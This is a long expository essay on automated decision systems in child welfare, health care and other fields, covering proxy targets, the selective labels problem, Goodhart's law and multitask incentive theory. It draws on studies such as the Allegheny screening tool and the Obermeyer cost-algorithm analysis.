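# Automated decision systems, measured proxies and the discretion of frontline staff

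## What automated decision systems measure, and who works with them

An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks, recommends or decides individual cases from recorded data. Hospitals use such systems to sort patients by urgency, schools to direct teachers to pupils who need help, and child-protection agencies to pick out reports that need investigation. Most of these systems work alongside frontline staff, such as nurses, caseworkers, call screeners and shop managers, who deal directly with the people, goods or places a decision concerns. These workers have always had some discretion, meaning they can choose among the permissible decisions in a case. A system can change how much discretion they have and what they pay attention to when they exercise it.

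Suppose a screener on a child-protection hotline takes a call from a neighbour who whispers and sounds frightened. The screener looks up the family and sees a low risk score. The score comes from the family's records, which do not include how the neighbour sounded on the call.

A similar case occurred in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Screeners there have worked since 2016 with a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed the hotline's staff, and heard about a call that received a low score. Staff sent it for investigation anyway because of what the caller alleged about a relative who was visiting the child. The model had no data on the visit, so staff were using information it lacked. One case cannot show that staff judge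 better than the model, because that would require outcomes from many calls.

Unrecorded evidence is what a worker knows about a case beyond what is in the system's data. Telephone workers gather a lot of it. According to *The telephone nursing dialogue process*, a review of research on the job, nurses on medical phone lines judge urgency partly from nonverbal cues and the caller's circumstances, and some touch their own body where the caller reports pain while confirming the location.

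Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) formalize the gap in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*. A model estimates the chance of an outcome Y from a set of features X, but has no access to other features, Z, that also influence Y. Some of Z is unknown to everyone, but the worker knows part of it, and that part is the unrecorded evidence. Some of this evidence, such as a tone of voice, is elusive, but some is already recorded outside the model's data. In one of their examples, an algorithm predicts how well comatose patients will recover after a cardiac arrest using only the electrical activity of the brain, while the physician also has a file of test results.

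### What a score is a score of

Every predictive system has a target variable, the recorded outcome that its designers built it to predict or improve. In Allegheny County, the target is a court order to remove a child from home. The model estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will issue that order within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The first version, built from nearly 77,000 past referrals and 800 administrative data features, also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The designers later dropped that second target because a high score on it could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

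A court-ordered removal is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for what the organisation wants to know, which here is whether a child is in danger. The substitution is easy to forget. The county's public web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the same score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Removal and harm are different events, because a judge may remove a child who would not have been harmed, and much harm is never brought to court.

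Organisations also measure the work itself with metrics, which are numbers they record and use to judge or steer work. Examples are the average length of a call and the share of reports that a team sends for investigation. A metric can also be a proxy. For example, an organisation may treat short calls as a sign of efficient service, regardless of what callers think of the service.

### Three forms of system

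A useful way to distinguish these systems is by what happens if the worker does nothing. If the system only informs, the worker sees a score and still has to make the decision. If it recommends, its output takes effect unless someone overrides it. If it decides alone, its output takes effect first, and a person gets involved only afterwards, if at all.

Allegheny County's tool does two of these jobs on the same screen. For many referrals, the screener sees a number from 1 to 20 and weighs it with everything else. The county's Department of Human Services has also set two defaults. If the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the screen shows a "high-risk protocol" label instead of the number, and the application selects an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the label reads "low-risk protocol" and the application selects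 dismissal. Intake supervisors can override both defaults, and regularly do. The county says the tool supports professional judgment and does not replace it. That describes the number fairly, but it fits the defaults less well, because a professional has to step in for her judgment to affect the outcome. The defaults also reflect the judgment of whoever sets the cut-offs.

Systems that decide alone are rarer where the stakes are high. Holstein and colleagues note that standard practice in those settings is to leave the decision with a person, and *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) rejects full automation in child welfare on ethical, legal and safety grounds. Software that answers emergency calls may come closer to deciding alone. Northeastern Global News (2026) reported one interviewee's warning that such software might take a pizza order literally, when first responders know it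 as a way of reporting domestic violence, and might miss a fearful whisper or a caller's tears. The interviewee was describing possible failures, not recorded ones.

An override is a worker's decision to depart from the system's score, recommendation or decision. Overriding is easy where the system only informs the worker, and much harder where the worker has to reverse something already done. Adherence is how often workers follow the system's output. Managers like to track it, but they cannot tell from the rate alone why it is high. The output may be good and staff may be right to follow it, or staff may have automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking.

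### Why organisations adopt them

The most obvious reason to use such a tool is the volume of decisions. Allegheny County's intake office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), staff have access to hundreds of data elements on the children and adults involved in each decision, far more than they can use systematically, and the tool reduces these to one number. Erin Dalton, speaking as director of the county department, said in an article carried by the Pulitzer Center that workers should not have to make 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information".

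Automated systems can also save money and time. Once a system is running, scoring another case costs almost nothing, whereas each extra hour of a nurse's time costs as much as the last. But the saving can be small where people still make the decision. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites an estimate from Colorado that a screening algorithm cut processing time per referral by about 5%.

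Consistency is a stronger argument, because unaided human judgment has a poor record on it. Two screeners can hear the same facts and decide differently, and the same screener may decide differently after a bad night. Psychologists call this scatter noise. Before Allegheny County had the tool, its screeners sent almost half of the lowest-risk cases for investigation and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. (The county seems to rank risk here by the model's own scores, so the figures show how far staff and model disagreed, and only indirectly how often staff were wrong.)

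Unlike noise, bias puts particular groups at a disadvantage. In the same years, the county's screeners sent investigators to Black children's families more often than to white children's, most markedly among cases the model would have scored as higher risk. Favouritism is an older problem, and Britain and the United States introduced competitive examinations for civil servants in the nineteenth century largely to stop politicians from giving posts to friends and supporters. Anyone who defends frontline discretion has to account for this history.

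Some evidence also suggests that staff with software do well. *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* compared 1,294 recorded calls to two Danish out-of-hours medical services. General practitioners, physicians from various specialities, and nurses with decision-support software had taken the calls, and a panel of 24 physicians judged every one. General practitioners underrated the urgency to a clinically relevant degree in 7.3% of their calls, compared with 3.7% for the nurses. The nurses also overrated urgency more often than the general practitioners did, in 9.1% of calls, so part of their safety came from caution, which sends more people to a doctor unnecessarily. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the nurses, who may simply be better at telephone triage.

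The last reason has more to do with defending decisions than with improving them. A score leaves a record that an auditor, a court or a newspaper can inspect, and a screener's hunch does not. *The Intersections between Sociology and STS* summarises the historian Theodore Porter's general version of this argument. During the Depression, American officials could use personal judgment to choose which public works to fund. After the war, in a climate of political distrust, they turned to cost-benefit and risk analysis because numbers looked rigorous, neutral and fair. Porter called such methods technologies of trust, without implying that the numbers were baseless. He argued that officials use them when other people no longer trust their judgment, and a child-protection agency is in roughly that position after a child has died.

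### The older worry about numbers

The worry that people who manage by numbers overlook everything else is much older than automated decision systems. The McNamara fallacy is the error of making decisions from quantitative observations alone. The sociologist Daniel Yankelovich named it in a 1971 speech on marketing, after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who had tracked the Vietnam War through body counts and similar statistics.

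*Nothing matters*, an article on qualitative research, reprints Yankelovich's description of a slide in four steps. People first measure whatever is easy to measure, which he thought fine as far as it went. They then disregard what is hard to measure or give it an arbitrary number, which he considered artificial and misleading. Next they presume that what is hard to measure is unimportant, which he called blindness. Finally they say that it does not exist, which he called suicide. McNamara himself reportedly provided an example in 1962, when Brigadier General Edward Lansdale told him that his list of war metrics left out the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara pencilled them in, then rubbed them out because Lansdale could not measure them.

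An organisation that uses a score based only on existing records automatically takes the first two steps. The other two are beliefs that only people can hold, so an agency can use an incomplete score for years without concluding that what the score leaves out is unimportant.

Two further sayings describe how using a measure can make it less reliable. Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, states that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's law, from a 1975 article on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart, states that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known wording, "When a measure becomes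 a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Three claims about measures

Critics of scoring systems often conflate three complaints: that the measure is inaccurate, that it is incomplete, and that it changes behaviour once in use. *Building less-flawed metrics* makes similar distinctions between unsuitable data, imperfect correlation with the goal, and perverse incentives. These distinctions matter because evidence about one complaint may have no bearing on the others.

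A measure is inaccurate when it gets wrong the thing it is meant to measure. One of the Allegheny County screeners told Kawakami and colleagues about a high score that seemed to come mainly from wrongly including a child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Vital City's *The Devil Is in the Details (of 911 Dispatch)* quotes a San Francisco dispatcher on passers-by who report a stranger in distress. Under the protocol, she has to ask whether the stranger is suicidal. The passer-by doesn't know, and the answer "I don't know" is counted as a sign of risk. Complaints about inaccuracy are the easiest to test. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared an algorithm's risk scores with hospital records that its developers had not had, and found that higher scores were indeed associated with more harm to children.

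That result does not answer the complaint about incompleteness, because a score can be right on average and badly wrong about a particular call. In an invented example, 1,000 calls concern families whose records look identical, and 20 of the calls end in serious harm to a child. Judged by the records alone, the risk is 2%, so a low score is accurate. If the screener hears fear in 50 of the calls, and 10 of those end in harm, the risk is 20% for those 50, ten times what the score implies, and about 1% for the other 950. But hearing fear helps only if it is linked to the risk of harm. If the screener hears it in 500 calls, and 10 of those end in harm, the risk for those 500 is still 2%, so hearing fear does not improve the prediction. The case of the visiting relative therefore shows that the score was incomplete, but not whether staff can identify the omissions that matter.

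The complaint about behaviour can apply even to a measure that was accurate and complete when it was introduced. Campbell's own example was the school test, which is a good guide to achievement while teachers teach normally but a worse one when the score becomes the goal of teaching. According to Kawakami and colleagues, the designers and administrators of Allegheny County's tool deliberately told screeners little about how it worked, because they feared that staff would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Behaviour can also change without cheating, through crowding out, in which unmeasured matters lose effort, attention or weight to measured ones. Honest workers crowd out other work when they spend the last ten minutes of a shift on the form that their manager will read.

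*En-risk to de-risk* points out that measuring what was previously left out may help with the McNamara fallacy but set off Goodhart's law. Medical phone lines offer a small example. Their triage tools rely mainly on set criteria and the intensity of symptoms, and call-handlers rarely ask callers how they see their own illness, according to *Impact of caller’s degree-of-worry on triage response in out-of-hours telephone consultations*. This randomised trial tested one possible remedy, asking callers to rate their own worry. The rating records some of the fear that can be heard in a caller's voice, but it also gives callers a reason to choose a high number once they learn that doing so gets them seen sooner.

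## How a case becomes a record, and what the record omits

Before the screener sees the score for the frightened neighbour's call, other people have chosen the form the screener fills in, the outcome the model predicts and the past cases it was trained on. Most of these people will never take a call themselves. With each choice they left something out, usually for a sensible reason.

### From the call to the score

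Agency officials, software suppliers and the lawmakers who demand statistics decide which fields a form has, often years before a case arrives and for another purpose, such as billing. If the hotline's form asks for the child's age, the type of allegation and the caller's relationship to the family, but has no field for how the caller sounds, the record omits her fear unless the screener types it into a notes box, where a language model that reads free text might pick it up. The fields also reflect what an agency looks for. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes administrative data in child welfare as narrow, full of gaps and confined to families' deficits. A file will probably include a child's old injuries but may leave out the grandmother who visits every evening.

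A worker then enters the data, with more discretion than the finished record shows. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021), a study of Danish caseworkers, cites earlier research on job centres in which caseworkers chose what to record and so influenced what an algorithm could later use. An unemployed person's file may contain colleagues' memos, papers from a union and a specialist's account of an illness. Staff negotiate over questions such as whether a document arrived before its deadline, but the screen shows only a yes or a no.

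Some workers enter whatever will get the result they want. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, caseworkers in one child-welfare system often altered scores on CANS, an assessment of children's needs, to raise foster parents' pay because good homes were scarce. Anyone who later fits a model to those scores will mistake the effect of a shortage of homes for a difference in children's needs. Instruments also introduce errors. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* points out that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, vary in accuracy with skin characteristics. A nurse can therefore copy a reading correctly and still record a wrong number.

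Managers and designers then choose the target. With Allegheny County's target, a court-ordered removal, harm that never reaches a court drops out.

To fit the model, analysts select past cases and features, and a program searches for the weights that best reproduce the target in those cases. Unusual facts get lost at this step because something that happened once in tens of thousands of referrals has almost no effect on the weights. The model will still return a number for a case unlike any before it. *Street-Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) gives the example of moderation software processing a post that contains a slur absent from its training data. The software will probably misclassify the post with high confidence.

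Finally, managers decide how the result appears on the screen. On a scale from 1 to 20, a family with almost no file can have the same score as a family with a thick file, even though its score is based on far less evidence. The screen also doesn't show that the score leaves out the caller's fear, so the screener has to notice that herself.

### Knowledge that never reaches the form

Some missing information is easy to record. The hotline could add a box for "caller sounded frightened" tomorrow, though it would take a few seconds per call and there would be some disagreement about what counts as frightened. The box is missing because somebody decided against it or nobody thought of it.

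Other information takes a lot of work to keep up to date. To know which relatives are staying with each family, the agency would have to ring every family every week. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this point in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), an argument against central economic planning. Much useful knowledge, he wrote, concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". It is scattered among many people, and much of it is out of date before a central office can compile it. One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by using otherwise empty or half-filled journeys of tramp steamers. He thought statisticians could not pass such knowledge to a central office because they have to lump together things that differ in ways that matter to the decision.

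Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide, using market prices to learn what she needs to know about everyone else. His argument only partly supports frontline discretion, because a child-protection agency has no prices. The screener knows the details of the call but not how the family compares with thousands of others, and a score is one way to provide that comparison.

Tacit knowledge is even harder to record, because the worker cannot put it into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." We recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how. An experienced nurse may likewise be sure that a patient is getting worse before she can name a symptom. Adding a field to the form does not help her, because she has nothing to type in it.

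Software can capture some tacit knowledge if it has the right data. Nobody could write down the rules for recognising a face, but software can now do it after training on correctly labelled photographs. Similarly, a model might learn to pick out frightened voices if an agency kept recordings of its calls and reliably knew how each case had turned out. A model fitted only to administrative files has no recordings to learn from, and often no reliable outcomes either.

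In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott showed what can happen when officials reorganise the world to suit their records. His example is German foresters who measured a forest by its timber and replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones grew poorly because the foresters had cleared away undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil healthy. Scott used the Greek word *metis* for the practical knowledge, learned in one place over many years, that such schemes ignore. It includes facts that would cost too much to collect and skills nobody can put into words.

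Local knowledge also includes local prejudice and error. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied judges who decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. An algorithm fitted to the judges' decisions suggested that a key problem was that they treated noise as a signal.

### Cost in place of need

The best-known example of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. Health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses more appointments and extra help from dedicated nurses. Places are scarce, so the systems use commercial software to choose patients. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, target and scores of one widely used algorithm. Outsiders can rarely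 get this information about a commercial product.

"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" examined 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year, which the health systems treated as a measure of need. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for a care-management programme. Those above the 55th were referred to their own doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

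The algorithm forecast spending about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of predicted risk, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the patients' health records, they found that Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending would underestimate their need. The likely reasons for the lower spending include poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors.

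To estimate the effect on who got a place, the researchers simulated a fairer cut-off, swapping healthier White patients above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way on different targets, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of that group were Black. The share was 21.0% for avoidable costs, meaning emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% for the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the target to chronic conditions had a price, since the top group then accounted for 12.1% of all spending instead of 16.5%. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the programme exists to save money or to treat illness, and no model can settle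 that for the people who run it. (The count of conditions is itself a proxy, because someone who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses.)

Doctors could have corrected the ranking but hardly did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the health system had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with undoing a small part of the bias, but the gap was not statistically significant in their own test.

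The manufacturer later repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the company then planned to build better measures of health into a later version.

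The case has since influenced how people document and regulate such systems. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, issued by a group of experts in 2024, asks dataset makers to state who chose the labels and to flag risky proxies, such as cost used as a measure of need. A US rule adopted the same year (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) requires health-care providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age and similar traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Because the duty depends on a tool's inputs and not on its target, the cost algorithm would have been covered for using age and sex, although neither caused its bias. Providers had to comply by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology reported in *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* that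 the health department's reorganisation had left future enforcement unclear.

Even a good measure of need might pick the wrong patients for extra care. Health systems assume that the neediest patients benefit most from it, but a later randomised trial gives some reason to doubt this. ReachMD reported on 93,379 insured adults whom a proprietary model had identified as likely to remain among the highest spenders. Some received care coordination by telephone and the rest usual care. Over 12 months, the calls did not reduce emergency visits, hospital admissions or total costs. The trial does not show whether the model picked people whom such calls could not help or whether the calls would not have helped anyone.

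### Outcomes that nobody observes

Obermeyer and colleagues could check the target because the hospital had health records for everyone. Often the outcome is missing for many cases, and those cases are not a random sample. The following six calls are invented.

| Call | Earlier reports on file | What the screener heard | Investigated? | Danger found? (target) | Other result of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
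| A | 0 | A worried teacher | Yes | No | None |
| B | 0 | A frightened neighbour | Yes | No | Agency got the family's heating restored |
| C | 0 | A calm relative | No | Unknown | No visit |
| D | 5 | A worried doctor | Yes | Yes | None |
| E | 5 | A worried teacher | Yes | Yes | None |
| F | 5 | A landlord in a dispute with the family | No | Unknown | No visit |

An analyst has only the number of earlier reports and, for investigated calls, whether the investigator found danger. She uses A, B, D and E to build a model that predicts danger after five reports and no danger after zero. It is right on all four calls, so its measured accuracy is 100%. Its accuracy on all six could be from 67% to 100%, because nobody knows whether there was danger in the homes that C and F were about.

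If she fills in the gap for F by assuming it resembles D and E, which look the same on file, the model may overestimate the family's risk. The screener dismissed F because she recognised a landlord with a grudge, and if she was right, the family is safer than the model predicts. The model may also underestimate the risk in C. If the calm relative was hiding something, the model repeats the screener's error, and nothing in the data would reveal it.

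The selective labels problem arises when people's earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), with bail as their example. A court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases him. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the same problem when he was a graduate student advising a small-loans company. If loan officers had approved an application that his model would have refused, he could look up whether the borrower repaid, but he had no such record for applications the officers had refused and his model would have approved, because no loan was made.

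D'Amour also explains how much this leaves open. Count a loan that ends in default as an error of cost 1, and the refusal of someone who would have repaid as an error of cost *c*. The possible difference in error cost between the officers and a model acting alone then spans a range of width

(1 + *c*) × (share of applicants whom the officers refused and the model would approve).

If that share is 10% and both errors cost the same, the range spans 0.2 per applicant. At one end every extra borrower defaults, and at the other they all repay. More applications of the same kind do not narrow the range.

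*The Selective Labels Problem* compares an algorithm with the most lenient decision-makers, who release or approve the most people and so leave the fewest gaps in the record of outcomes. A randomised trial can measure exactly the difference between staff who have a model's advice and staff who don't, but it can only set limits on how the model would do alone.

Inconsistent staff help too, which complicates the argument for automating to make decisions consistent. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, models noisy decisions as accidental experiments. A screener who investigates a call she would normally dismiss learns something that consistent colleagues would not. If every screener always dismisses calls like C, there are no outcomes for those calls. Statisticians usually correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the scarce cases, but here they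 have no cases to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the experts knew. It proposes using the experts' agreement to fill some of the gaps, which is reasonable if they agree because they are right but harmful if they share a prejudice.

### Outcomes that the target leaves out

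The outcome of Call B is known. The investigator found no danger, as the model predicted, but the visit also got the heating back on. If the agency followed the model, it would dismiss the next call like this one and the household would go without that help, but the model's accuracy would still be 100%.

Economists call this an omitted payoff, a result that the decision-maker cares about but the target leaves out. Suppose an investigation is worth *Y* + *W*, where *Y* is the value of finding danger and *W* is the value of everything else it achieves. A model that ranks calls by predicted *Y* puts them in the right order only if *W* is about the same for every call or rises with *Y*. In the table, *W* varies between calls and does not rise with *Y*. A hospital would make the same mistake if it ranked patients for hip replacements by how long they were likely to live, since a patient with few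 years left may be in the most pain.

Omitted payoffs also make it unfair to judge staff by the target alone. A judge who releases a defendant with a high predicted risk may have misjudged him, or she may have given weight to something the prediction leaves out. The 2018 version of *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* tested two such payoffs, violent crime and racial disparity, and found that an algorithm's choices could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. That is a good answer for these two payoffs, but it required data on both. A court that doesn't record whether a defendant lost his job while in jail, or left a child with nobody to look after her, cannot run the same test for those harms.

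### Why high accuracy does not reveal the omission

An analyst calculates accuracy only by comparing predictions with the recorded target in the cases that have one. The model's measured accuracy is therefore 100% whether the child in call C was in danger or safe, and the heating in call B doesn't affect it either.

Accuracy tests are still useful because they catch failures that staff cannot. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. The model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A test on 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not noticed this because they saw the alerts one patient at a time. The cost algorithm, however, would have passed such a test. According to *Representational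 Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026), a conventional validity check would have accepted cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity and cleared the model.

Choosing the model that best predicts a proxy can worsen predictions of the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, consider two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed district. Police there make more arrests for the same conduct, so that person has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. If the district itself has little effect on conduct, adding it to the model improves the prediction of arrests and worsens the prediction of crime. Their rule is to leave out a feature if, with the other features held fixed, its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite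 signs.

They tried this on patient data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in synthetic form to protect privacy. Both of their models predicted cost, one from 150 features, including past spending and demographics, and the other from only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, however many places the programme had.

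The analysts could see this only because the data included a measure of health as well as cost. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls a biased label "fundamentally unobservable" from observational data alone, and recommends consulting people who know the field or comparing the label with other outcomes. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tested a method for comparing candidate targets on a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, and reported that this was enough to identify the least biased one. The candidates were total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, all of which were already in the data.

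## Why effort moves towards the work that is measured

Many measures change how staff spend their hours, unlike the hospital's cost algorithm, which nobody there was trying to score well on. A caseworker whose manager pays, promotes or praises her for closing files will probably close more of them and spend less time on her other work.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of why effort moves towards measured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why so many employees earn a fixed wage even where good measures of their output exist. Earlier models, which gave each worker a single task, implied that employers should pay for results far more often than they do. The main drawback of such pay in those models was risk. Results depend partly on luck, so a worker on commission has an uncertain income and wants higher average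 pay to compensate.

Most jobs involve more than one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and practice in speaking and writing, and to teach the narrow basic skills that standardised tests cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom use a model to show the conditions under which the opponents are right.

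### One measured task and one unmeasured task

Suppose a worker puts effort *t*₁ into a task her employer can measure and effort *t*₂ into one he cannot. The employer gains *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) from her work. The burden on her, which includes tiredness and lost free time, is *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂). He sees only *t*₁ plus some random error, and he pays her a fixed wage plus a rate *α* for each unit he sees.

The worker increases her effort on the measured task, *t*₁, until the pay for one more unit would only just make up for the added burden. The unmeasured task pays nothing extra, but she may still do some of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people can enjoy work up to a limit, so she carries on until more of it would be a burden.

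A higher rate *α* raises *t*₁, but it can raise or lower *t*₂, the effort on the unmeasured task. If effort on one task makes further effort on the other harder, as when both take up the same hours, the tasks are substitutes and *t*₂ falls. If effort on one makes the other easier, they are complements and *t*₂ rises.

As long as the worker does some of each task, the best rate for employer and worker together is

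*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) ÷ (1 + *rσ*² × (*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are how quickly the cost of extra effort on each task rises, and *C*₁₂ is how much effort on one raises the cost of effort on the other. For every unit of effort the measured task gains, the unmeasured task loses *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ units. The top line is therefore the gain on measured work minus the loss on unmeasured work. The bottom line allows for risk and grows with the worker's dislike of risk, *r*, and the size of the random error, *σ*².

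If the loss on unmeasured work equals the gain, the best rate is zero, and if the loss is larger, the best rate is negative. An employer who fears that staff are neglecting part of their work cannot fix this by measuring the other part more accurately. Even with a perfect measure of *t*₁, when *σ*² is zero and the denominator is 1, the numerator still includes the loss.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider the extreme case in which a worker cares only about her total hours, not how she divides them between tasks. Their example is a contractor remodelling a house. The homeowner can check whether he finishes on time but cannot measure his courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and they assume the job is worth nothing if he neglects these completely. If he earns a fixed price, he works for as long as he finds the work agreeable and is willing to divide his time as the homeowner prefers.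 If he earns a bonus for speed, he puts every hour into speed and the job is worthless. Penalising speed would also be worse than a fixed price, because he would put no effort into finishing on time. The best contract therefore has no bonus for speed, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

This result depends on the tasks competing for effort and on the unmeasured task being important. It also requires the worker to do some useful work without a bonus. If the contractor would do no work on a fixed price, the homeowner loses nothing by offering him a bonus.

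### A day of ten hours

In an invented example, a benefits caseworker splits a ten-hour day between processing cases (*a* hours) and listening to clients (*b* hours). The value of her day is *a* × *b*, because a quick decision on a case she has misunderstood is worth nothing, and so is a long conversation that never leads to a decision. If she spends five hours on each, the value is 25.

Her manager now offers a bonus for processing, so she switches to eight hours of processing and two of listening. The metric rises by 60%, from 5 to 8, while the value falls from 25 to 16. The manager, who sees only the metric, may well conclude that the bonus is working and increase it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's extreme case, she would stop listening and the value would fall to zero. A later theorem on omitted attributes gives a similar result for software.

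The bonus may also persuade her to work longer, which is usually the reason for offering one. But if she works 12 hours and spends all the extra time on processing, she does 10 hours of processing and 2 hours of other work. The value is then 20, which is still less than she achieved in ten hours without a bonus.

Incentives can also help. If the caseworker had started with two hours of processing and eight of listening, the value would have been 16, and a bonus that moved her to five hours of each would have raised it to 25. Some offices do have staff who are kind to clients but months behind with their claims. The metric rises whether the bonus does good or harm, so to judge its effect a manager needs to know how staff were dividing their time beforehand.

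The loss also depends on the value being *a* × *b*. If it were *a* + *b*, it would be 10 however she divided the day, and the bonus would do no harm. Real work falls between the two cases. A parcel sorter's courtesy adds a little to the value of her sorting, but a child-protection screener who doesn't listen to the caller may get the whole decision wrong.

### Weak rewards and separate jobs

An employer who can't reward the unmeasured task directly can make it relatively more attractive by lowering the reward for the measured one. The employer can also restrict other uses of the worker's time. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this is one reason bureaucrats on fixed wages face stricter rules about personal business at work than salespeople on commission.

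The employer can also redesign the jobs. In their model, it is best to give the most easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and the remaining tasks to another, with weak ones. A school could have one teacher for basic skills and another for higher-level thinking. Dividing a benefits caseworker's job would be harder, because the person who decides a claim needs to have understood the client, and relying on a colleague's notes brings back all the problems of turning a case into a record.

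Holmstrom and Milgrom point to contracts that fit the theory. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit reward for profit or sales. In the model, this difference arises because franchisees own their restaurants and so have their own reasons to protect the long-term value, which a hired manager on a high commission might neglect. In the electronics industry, how hard it was to measure individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales force or used independent representatives.

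This evidence is about the contracts firms choose, and firms may choose them for other reasons. Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves suggest one for home remodelling. Clients often change the design midway, which would nullify any clause about the finishing date. Researchers can find out whether workers shift their effort only by observing the work that the employer does not observe.

### Secret inspectors in Chinese factories

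*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) studied 126 workers at five firms in Fujian province who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and attachments for GPS devices. The firms recorded how much each worker produced, but they checked the quality of no more than 5% of items and did not trace faults to individual workers. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly examined every worker's output and counted the defects.

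Each session began with a baseline round. For the next round, usually a day, half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and the other half received one that only encouraged them to work hard. The bonus came to about 40% of base pay. The groups then swapped, so the researchers could compare each worker with herself under both conditions. Nobody on the factory floor knew about the experiment.

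Compared with the encouraging letter alone, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. Defects were rare. As a share of all the mistakes a worker could have made, they averaged 0.9% at baseline, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. In these raw averages, the bonus increased defects by about a third over the letter alone, and the difference narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.060). The 72.4% estimate comes from a regression that allows for differences between workers.

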